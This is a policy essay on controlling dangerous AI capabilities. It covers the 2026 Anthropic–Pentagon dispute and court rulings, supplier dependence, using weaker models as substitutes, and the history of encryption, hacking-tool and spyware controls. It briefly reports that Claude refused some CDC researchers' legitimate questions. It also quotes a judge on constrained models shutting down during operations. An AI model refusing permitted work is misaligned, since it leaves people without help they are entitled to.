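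The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, but much of that fall came before the 2000 commitment to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The 2000 commitment had no deadline, no agreed measure of a weapon's role and no inspectors, so a new government could reverse course without clearly breaking it.

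A similar commitment for AI might be a promise not to use models for certain military tasks. American policy is moving in the other direction. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that treats AI as a race in which "speed wins". Under that strategy, exercises that use too little AI could lose funding. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues that armed forces adopt AI faster than businesses because taxpayers and civilians bear much of the consequences of mistakes, and secrecy hides many of them. If he is right, a military is unlikely to rely less on AI unless somebody outside it insists.

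### Human control over nuclear use

Governments have agreed on one narrow limit, which is to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in 2022, and President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed it in November 2024.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026. They identified eight ways to use AI in nuclear forces, from maintenance to launch decisions, and thought the risk varied greatly between them. Using AI to predict when equipment will need repair could be fairly safe, but using it to advise leaders during a crisis could be extremely dangerous. One panelist argued that slow human communication can prevent escalation because it gives governments time to talk to each other before they act.

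The Federation of American Scientists proposes explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions and a special testing regime for nuclear systems. It also warns that safer uses may gradually expand into more sensitive ones.

Human control over nuclear launches is an unusually easy norm to accept, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. But it may mean little in practice. A president could have ten minutes to respond to a warning from one AI system, using options drafted by another. The president would still make the decision, but with almost no way to check the information behind it. A stronger norm would also cover early warning and planning, though foreign governments could hardly verify compliance because nuclear command systems are secret.

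### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether a supplier could limit military uses of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

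In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that a company is a danger to national security, while using the act implies that it is essential.

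Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and forbade anyone doing business with the military to have commercial dealings with Anthropic. A week later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove the company's products from all their systems.

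Anthropic's limits would have given AI a smaller role in war and surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to rely less on Anthropic, but not less on AI. According to Sullivan, it had signed contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. During the dispute, it made further agreements with the other three companies. The phase-out therefore mostly moved the same kind of work to other suppliers.

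### Seven months to remove Claude

Less than 24 hours after Hegseth announced the label, the military reportedly used Claude in launching operations against Iran. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military had also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

The phase-out ran past its deadline. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* relays a BBC investigation in which several people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which is run by the data company Palantir and used by analysts to review satellite images and drone footage. Maven passed information to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page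 reports for commanders.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, but the Pentagon's own timetable supports the claim of a delay. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department still had classified work to move. A spokesperson later confirmed to MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

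Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove a model once an organisation has built it into its systems. The Pentagon had a large budget, several other suppliers and an order from the president, and it still needed about seven months. A smaller organisation might have a simpler system to change, but it would have fewer people to do the work.

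The government found it hardest to give up Anthropic's most dangerous model. According to press reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos in April, while the label was in force. The BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Mythos models throughout the dispute. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and fixing software flaws. If a capability seems unique, a user may keep using it even after officially rejecting its supplier.

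### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
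| Must the risk come from hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Later steps | The ruling was still in place in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond first. The Pentagon had originally claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the court found that the company could not access, change or switch off a model it had already delivered. A new version would have to go through the military's own security tests. On 4 March, one day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the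 two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Lin also struck down the wider bans on Anthropic's business. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's judgment was reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory influence it through updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under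 FASCSA* (2026).

The majority relied partly on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), America's public health agency, where Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. If a filter on a dual-use capability sometimes blocks legitimate work, it can give a customer, and now a court, a reason to call the product unreliable.

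The case was unresolved in late November. On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear it, but based this on only three similar pro-government rulings that the court had overturned since 2018.

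Neither side had softened its position. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said Anthropic was still a risk because it refused to allow weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits in the California court's record.

### Who was right about the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that soldiers need to know in advance what their equipment will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in one meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits,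 but a commander under attack could hardly depend on that.

This argument justifies choosing another supplier. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could switch and repeatedly offered to help. The argument is a much weaker reason for punishing Anthropic or barring contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. The government later narrowed its claims in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for non-military customers. They said that under the label struck down in California, contractors could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for military systems.

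MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former officials who served under presidents of both parties. They warned that developers would avoid safeguards if any limit the Pentagon disliked could lead to this label. Anthropic could survive the penalty. It says it lost billions in business, but it raised $81.3 billion in a record stock market listing in November. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might well drop the limits the Pentagon disliked.

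The dispute also shows the weakness of a limit that exists only in one company's contract. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model without the limit, it can still do what the company refused to allow with its own product. Lasting limits on military AI would therefore have to come from legislation or an agreement between governments.

### When a foreign supplier can disappear

The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was a warning to users outside the United States. Foreign customers and governments had no say in the American order that caused it, and the first exemptions went only to American organisations, although Glasswing also had partners abroad.

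The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that countries may now avoid American AI because the United States could withhold access at will, and that they would probably turn to Chinese models. This was a prediction, published on 29 June, before the order ended, and the essay gives no example of a government or customer that had switched. The best-known customer response was Legion LegalTech's lawsuit.

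The shutdown was also only a mild test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for just three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Few customers could have built much around Fable 5 in that time. Hospitals might face the same slow work that delayed the Pentagon if an order removed a model they had used for two years. An American decision about a shared system could also hurt allies. Some use Maven to exchange intelligence with Washington, so they too had an interest in which models the Pentagon removed.

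Using two suppliers is an obvious precaution, but two American companies give a foreign customer much less protection than they seem to, because US government orders could affect both. In late June the government was limiting access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent. If half of the risk comes from government orders that would affect both suppliers, the chance is about 2.5 per cent, ten times as high.

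A model from another country reduces the shared risk, but renting it over the internet makes the customer depend on a different foreign government. Downloading an open-weight model gives better protection against a cut-off, since nobody can withdraw the copy, but the user must provide computers and staff and may have to accept weaker performance. The Stimson Center adds that people can adapt open models cheaply to local languages and needs, which makes them attractive in poorer countries even apart from the risk of a shutdown.

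Most organisations should probably keep a tested fallback for essential work and use the best model for everything else. They should practise switching before they need to, because a contract with a second supplier is of little use if nobody has connected its model to their systems. These precautions would reduce their dependence on a single supplier but not the danger of the capability, and might even spread the capability by encouraging more organisations to run powerful open models.

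### How reactors and blood banks changed their materials

Replacing a hazardous material can reduce the danger without losing the material's benefits. From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union helped other countries build research reactors, many of which came to use highly enriched uranium. Some of this fuel was about 93 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and was suitable for a bomb. It was often kept at universities and institutes that were far less protected than weapons sites.

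In 1978 the United States began an effort to convert these reactors to uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which is much harder to use in a weapon. A reactor still needs enough uranium-235 to run, and supplying the same amount takes about 4.7 times as much uranium at 19.75 per cent enrichment as at 93 per cent. Engineers therefore had to develop denser fuels that would fit the existing reactors.

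By the early 2020s, American officials counted more than 100 research reactors and medical isotope plants worldwide that had either converted from highly enriched uranium or shut down. This figure overstates substitution because it includes the closures. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies found that 74 civilian research reactors still used highly enriched uranium. Some of the most powerful could not convert because no suitable fuel was ready.

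Blood banks faced a similar problem with caesium-137. They irradiate some donated blood so that the donor's white cells cannot attack a patient with weak immunity. Many of their machines contained it as caesium chloride, a powder that dissolves in water and spreads easily, which makes it attractive for a dirty bomb. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine containing the same powder. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

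X-ray machines can treat blood as well as caesium machines can, and they give off no radiation when switched off. A US government programme encouraged hospitals to replace their caesium machines by paying for their removal and part of the cost of new ones. In 2018 Congress set a goal of eliminating caesium blood irradiators in the United States by the end of 2027. The programme had replaced more than 100 caesium machines by the early 2020s. Removal has risks too, and in 2019 contractors in Seattle accidentally cut into a caesium source while preparing to remove it, contaminating 13 people.

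Both programmes worked best where a substitute could do the same job and someone helped pay for it. Hospitals could still use irradiated blood, and most reactor operators could continue their research. Progress was slow where the safer material could not match the old one.

### Could a weaker model do the job?

For AI, the equivalent would be to use the least dangerous model that can do a task well. This already happens in part when Fable 5's filters detect a risky request and an older model answers it. Some customers also choose cheaper models for ordinary work, regardless of safety. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to require applicants for its strongest cyber models to show that a weaker one would not be enough.

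Several results suggest that weaker models can do much of the legitimate work in cybersecurity. Businesses patched flaws quickly with Claude Opus 4.7, Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, and the specialised systems in DARPA's contest, built before Mythos, repaired most of the planted flaws. Open-source maintainers already have a long backlog, so most of them need help repairing flaws more than they need help finding more.

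None of these cases included both a comparison of a weaker and a stronger model on the same legitimate work and a measurement of what an attacker would lose. A proper test needs both. Suppose a strong model completes 180 of 200 real defensive tasks and a weaker one completes 150. On a separate set of 100 attacks, the strong model succeeds 80 times and the weaker one 8 times. Switching to the weaker model would preserve 83 per cent of the defensive benefit and remove 90 per cent of the offensive ability. That would be a very good trade for a product sold to everyone, provided the 30 lost tasks were not the most important ones.

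Cybersecurity defenders might be worse off if they relied on weaker models, because their needs depend on the attacker's tools. An X-ray machine, by contrast, treats blood equally well whether or not somebody else owns a caesium source. A defender who used only weaker models might never find a flaw like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, while an attacker with a stronger model could. Critical software therefore needs testing with the best models available, even if its maintainers can write most of the patches with weaker ones.

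Specialised models could separate useful work from dangerous work more cleanly. A company could train a small model to recognise malware or check that a patch works without making it good at planning an intrusion. Cisco's Antares models, which look for flaws in code, are a step in this direction. Such models would still be dual-use, because a list of flaws also helps attackers, but attackers would have to do more of the remaining work themselves.

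Substitution looks more promising in biology. A student or a hospital laboratory rarely needs detailed help with dangerous viruses, and filtering such material from training data has had little effect on small models' other abilities. Doctors also do not need a model that matches an attacker's to treat patients. The few researchers who need the dangerous knowledge, for example to develop vaccines, could apply for vetted access to a stronger model. Developers could test this arrangement now by giving biologists a filtered model for their normal work and recording how often they need the unfiltered one.

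## How did controls on encryption, hacking tools and spyware fare?

Before AI models could write exploits, governments tried to control other software that was useful to many people and dangerous in some hands. The United States restricted exports of encryption in the 1990s, 41 countries agreed to license hacking tools in 2013, and several governments have pressured companies that sell spyware since 2021. The encryption controls mostly collapsed, and the control on hacking tools survived only after governments narrowed it. The spyware measures have had little visible effect on the market so far.

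### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide messages from US intelligence agencies. The government therefore classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes the US rules on encryption exports as they stood by the late 1990s. Putting a program on a website counted as an export if foreigners could download it. Encryption code needed a licence if it was on a floppy disk but not if it was printed in a book. Officials decided whether each export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", with no more specific test. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An exporter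 could not challenge a refusal in court.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for breaking the export law but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, and by then a conviction could not have removed PGP from foreign computers.

### Bernstein's four pages of code

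Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short, fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle that turned such a function into a cipher. Two people who share a secret key can use the function to produce the same stream of unpredictable numbers. The sender adds the numbers to a message to scramble it, and the recipient subtracts them to read it.

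Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages. Bernstein left out the hash function, so the program could not encrypt anything until someone added one, and many were publicly available. He wanted to show that the distinction in the rules made no sense. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, a plain-English version of it, and even his academic paper. The department said the paper was exempt only after he sued.

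In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it. Cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, which lets the government stop speech before it happens. Such a scheme needs clear criteria, a short deadline and prompt review by a court, and the export rules had none of these. The majority also held that speech keeps its protection when it has a practical use, rejecting the government's argument that code is different because it can make a machine do something.

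The judges did not decide whether the same protection covers object code, the translated version that a computer runs. They noted that the government might be able to block a publication that would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would cause such damage.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the ruling and agreed to hear the case again. Before the new hearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the litigation continued into 2003. Because the 1999 opinion was withdrawn, it is not binding precedent, though its reasoning may still persuade other judges.

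### Why the encryption controls gave way

The government was trying to stop people copying something short, cheap and easy to understand. A foreign army could download PGP or hire a mathematician, while an American company had to wait for a licence. The controls also discouraged criticism. The Ninth Circuit cited a National Research Council report in which software sellers said they had reason to hide their dissatisfaction because they depended on the officials who granted licences.

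Demand for encryption was also growing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan credit court rulings and executive action with ending most of the restrictions, and note that online shopping and banking came to depend on encryption. The government had also proposed requiring a "backdoor" for reading private messages, but this would have weakened the same systems that protected people's money.

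Even if the controls never stopped experts, they may have delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, and most people use whatever security comes with their software. Outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence the United States gained from any delay, because its agencies do not publish what they read. In 2015, companies still had to register many encryption products with the government and submit them for review.

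### Licensing the kit behind an intrusion

The control on hacking tools began as a human rights measure. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces it to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its members agree on a common list, but each country has to write the controls into its own law. In December 2013 they added a control related to "intrusion software".

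The drafters were targeting products such as FinFisher, which its maker sold to secret police agencies, according to Just Security. They did not want to control individual exploits, which may be only a few lines long, whereas a surveillance product is a large system that takes many hours to build.

They defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's defences, and then either takes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the tools used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself. Suppose a police force secretly puts a spying program on a suspect's phone. Under this control, an exporter would need a licence for the console from which officers direct the program, but not for the program itself.

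This wording caused difficulty because it described what software does, and defenders' software does many of the same things. Penetration testers also use tools to deliver exploits and control the compromised machines. Security products often change how other programs run. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign company may have to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as controlled know-how.

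The American draft rule made these problems worse. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The draft explicitly covered penetration-testing products and unpublished research on software flaws. Officials would refuse licences by default for anything that contained or supported zero-day exploits, and they could ask applicants for source code. Sharing know-how with a foreign colleague inside the United States could also require a licence.

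The draft rule drew almost 300 comments, many warning that it could cripple legitimate security research. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Hinck notes that human rights groups joined the industry in opposing the draft, even though other rights campaigners had originally demanded such controls. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft and decided to renegotiate the international text.

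### How the wording changed

The first attempt failed in December 2016, when the other members would not accept narrower language. A year later they agreed to three main changes.

| What the control covered | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For its "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
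| Software updates | No exception | Excludes tools that only provide basic updates and upgrades |
| Know-how | Technology for developing intrusion software | The same, except when people exchange it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" |

Many harmless programs communicate with intrusion software, including those defenders use to study it, but far fewer command it. The new wording therefore focused on the part of a surveillance product that lets an operator direct an attack.

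The exemption covers know-how shared to fix a flaw or deal with an attack, provided the recipient is responsible for doing or coordinating that work. A researcher can therefore explain an exploit to the company whose software has the flaw, wherever that company is. Explaining it privately to a foreign friend who is just curious may still require a licence. The members left the broad definition of intrusion software unchanged, and Hinck thought it might still include legitimate security products.

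### From the code to the customer

The United States adopted the revised control in 2021 and, according to International Trade Insights, delayed its start until 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added a broad exception that lets companies export most of these tools to eligible customers without applying for a licence.

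Suppose an American company sells a tool for delivering exploits in authorised security tests. It can supply a German bank under the exception. It can also supply a Chinese hospital, because hospitals, banks and insurers get favourable treatment in every country not under embargo. A private security consultancy in China qualifies only if it needs the tool to help fix flaws or respond to attacks, and a Chinese government agency does not qualify. The exception never applies when the seller has reason to know that the customer will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. Read literally, this rule requires a licence for secret surveillance even when the customer is a friendly country's police force.

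This version is much better than the 2015 draft because it puts most of the burden on the sales most likely to lead to abuse. BIS used 2020 exports in related existing categories to estimate the burden. Of 980 shipments, 120 went to destinations where the exception would not apply, and those 120 made up less than 5 per cent of the total value.

However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirms that the rule exempts published software. This leaves a large gap, since a company may need a licence to sell a hacking tool to a foreign agency that could download a similar one for free. The exemption protects open research, and BIS could hardly remove it without reopening the dispute over Bernstein's code.

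There is little evidence that the control kept surveillance products from repressive governments. In an encouraging early sign, Just Security reported that VUPEN, a leading seller of zero-day exploits, had promised to supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. The European Union has had the control since 2015, and Hinck describes later revelations that European companies had sold surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators.

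### Pressure on spyware companies

Companies such as Israel's NSO Group sell governments commercial spyware, a finished service for breaking into phones and reading what is on them, including messages sent with strong encryption. Police use it against organised crime, and some governments have used it against journalists and opposition politicians.

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that officials would by default refuse any licence to supply them with American technology. The listing made it harder for NSO to buy what it needed but did not forbid it from selling spyware to other governments.

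In March 2023 President Biden issued an executive order barring American agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant risk to national security or that foreign governments might use improperly. Companies that hoped to sell to the US government therefore had a reason to choose their other customers carefully. The order did not ban all commercial spyware or restrict hacking tools that agencies build for themselves.

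The Treasury Department went further in 2024 and imposed sanctions on seven people tied to Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware. Predator can infect a phone without its owner tapping on anything. But on 30 December 2025 the department removed three of the seven from its sanctions list, though Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, remained on it. An official quoted in Reuters' *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025) said the three had shown they were separating themselves from Intellexa.

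If the official was right, the sanctions partly worked, since they are meant to persuade people to leave the business. But the Treasury published no explanation. MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* quotes John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, asking whether the three had fully stopped the sanctioned work and what they were doing now. Without answers, other executives don't know what they would have to do to get off the list, and the public can't check whether these three did it.

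WhatsApp won a more specific restriction by suing NSO for attacking its users. In October 2025 a judge ordered NSO to stop targeting them. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports that the judge also reduced the damages because she considered the jury's award of about $167 million excessive. The order restricts a particular use of NSO's spyware, whoever the customer is, and WhatsApp can go back to court if NSO disobeys. But it protects only WhatsApp users, and only from NSO.

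### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on common standards for this market. It covers what diplomats call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, including spyware, software flaws and hackers for hire. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is non-binding, and 27 countries had signed it by July 2026.

Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. They say companies should vet customers, build in safeguards, monitor and report misuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Companies should also "consider" remedies for victims. The guidelines cover investors too, but carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply would have to come from governments that buy the tools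 or license their export.

Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 countries adopted the Pall Mall Process guidelines for offensive cyber tools. The United States adopted them, although human rights groups thought the text fell short, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* notes that Greece did not. Greece had signed the 2025 code, and it faces a scandal over the alleged use of Predator spyware against a journalist, an opposition leader and dozens of others.

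The process has had trouble reaching the companies that matter most. In 2025 The Record reported criticism that the participating companies did not sell the kind of services repressive governments use to pursue their critics abroad. Lawfare published a broader objection that nobody had explained how to measure "responsible use" and that pressure might drive the trade underground. A secret trade would be harder to monitor but probably smaller, because banks and skilled engineers tend to avoid illegal businesses.

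### Has the spyware market changed?

The spyware market remains large. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other entities in 42 countries. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought some kind of intrusion capability. These counts of participants and buyers do not show how many people governments have spied on, or whether that number has fallen.

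The most direct evidence about the code for states is discouraging. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) describes a study that found little evidence of changed behaviour in any country that had signed. Seven signatories, including the United States, France, Germany and Italy, still hosted spyware companies or the infrastructure for using intrusion tools. The Tech Accord is a coalition of technology companies, and spyware attacks some of their products, so it has an interest in stricter rules. The presence of spyware companies is weak evidence of a breach, because the code does not ban the trade. The failure to find any clear change is stronger evidence that the code has had little effect, though it was only about a year old.

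One reason to expect slow progress is that the governments that sign the code also buy the tools, and some have companies at home that make them. Computertrends' *Británie a Francie představily první pravidla pro firmy obchodující s hackerskými nástroji* reports that some participants complained Britain and France were trying to limit other countries' access while supporting their own industries.

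### Code, tool, buyer or use

The controls worked on different parts of the problem, and the software also differed in how much a user needed its maker.

| | Encryption | Hacking tools | Commercial spyware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments controlled | The code | The tool and the know-how, with exceptions that depend on the buyer and the use | The seller's supplies and finances, government purchases and, in the WhatsApp case, the use |
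| How easily people could copy it | Very easily, since a cipher fits on a few pages | Easily for published tools, less so for commercial systems | With difficulty, since customers depend on the seller for support and new exploits |
| What happened | Government loosened the rules around 2000 | Members narrowed the control in 2017 | Some companies and executives faced penalties, but the market persisted |

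Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI most directly with encryption, and use the history of encryption to argue against extraordinary restrictions on AI models. The comparison fits open-weight models well, since nobody can recall them either, but hosted models less so, because customers never get a copy. The balance of benefits may also differ. Encryption could help criminals hide their own messages but not read other people's, while a model that writes exploits can help attackers break into other people's computers.

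Bernstein's legal argument would also be harder to make for a model's weights. The Ninth Circuit protected source code because people write it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights to learn someone's ideas, so a court might treat them more like object code, on which the judges gave no opinion. A research paper about the model, or the source code for training it, would have a much stronger claim to protection.

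Hosted models are more like hacking tools that run remotely. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 guidance, which is consistent with its earlier advice on remote software, a penetration tester who runs a tool for a foreign client from a US server is not exporting it, but may need a licence if the client downloads it. The Commerce Department departed from this reasoning when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

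Under the same guidance, an exploit is not a controlled item, but unpublished know-how for developing one can be. A hosted model could therefore send a foreign customer a finished exploit without triggering this control, while detailed private instructions for writing exploits might trigger it. The distinction made sense when it was drafted in 2013, because turning know-how into an exploit took a skilled person, but it makes less sense when a model can produce the exploit on request.

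The 2017 exemptions resemble vetted access to AI models, since both depend on who receives help and for what purpose. But a researcher who meets the legal definition of vulnerability disclosure can share know-how without asking permission, while someone who wants OpenAI's Daybreak has to apply and may be refused. Applications are harder on honest users than a legal exemption, but they give the developer a chance to stop dishonest users in advance.

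Spyware companies have almost as much control over their customers as AI developers that host their own models. They can withhold updates and support, and without updates phone spyware soon becomes less useful, because phone makers fix the flaws it depends on. The November guidelines call for much the same measures from these companies that OpenAI and Anthropic already use for their strongest cyber models. But identity checks work differently for spyware, because the seller usually knows exactly which government is buying, and that government may itself be the abuser. A police agency that spies on journalists would pass any identity check, so the seller would have to look at whom the agency targets.

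According to Computertrends, the Pall Mall organisers plan to continue their work partly because AI and automation raise new questions for governments and companies. One question is whether a developer that sells a general-purpose model able to write exploits is selling a commercial intrusion capability. If governments decide it is, the developer would fall under the same voluntary guidelines as NSO, even though most of the developer's customers want help with ordinary work.

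## Do the norms that govern weapons fit AI capabilities?

If governments decided that a model able to write exploits was a weapon, they could borrow rules much stricter than the voluntary guidelines for spyware companies. Since 1945 they have established treaties, inspection agencies and taboos around nuclear and chemical weapons. These measures reflect exceptionalism, the view that a technology is so unlike others that it needs its own, stricter rules. Some of these measures would suit AI capabilities much better than others.

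### Who decides what counts as nuclear?

The historian Hecht (2009), in *Africa and the Nuclear World*, describes how supporters and opponents of the atomic bomb both presented it as fundamentally different from anything people had made before. Governments acted on that idea by creating atomic energy agencies with their own funding and rules, and specialists began to study radiation separately from other workplace hazards. Hecht calls this nuclear exceptionalism. She accepts that radiation causes cancer, but argues that physics alone has never settled which workplaces, materials and countries count as nuclear.

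Uranium mines are her main example. France's atomic energy commission treated its mines as nuclear workplaces from the start. Its staff measured miners' exposure to radiation and to radon, a radioactive gas, and had collected 35,000 radon samples by 1962. The American commission insisted that uranium mines were ordinary mines and left safety to agencies that lacked the expertise and authority to enforce a standard. American health researchers had 6,000 samples, and mine owners let them in only if they agreed not to tell the miners why they were there. By the time Congress made compensation available in 1990, dozens of former miners had died of lung cancer and other diseases. The French classification did not guarantee safety, though, and former miners there remember badly ventilated shafts and uneven monitoring.

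Macfarlane (2012), in *Nuclear impacts*, retells another of Hecht's examples. In 1957 South Africa wanted a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, but it had only uranium mines. It argued successfully that mining counted as a nuclear activity. About a decade later, governments left mines out of the inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because, according to Hecht, they now wanted to trade uranium as an ordinary commodity.

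The American testing framework for AI has a similar boundary, since it leaves out American open-weight models. Giving a danger a special label can bring in money, experts and inspections. But officials may draw the label's boundary to suit trade or politics, which can leave people outside it with less protection from much the same danger.

### How the bomb became taboo

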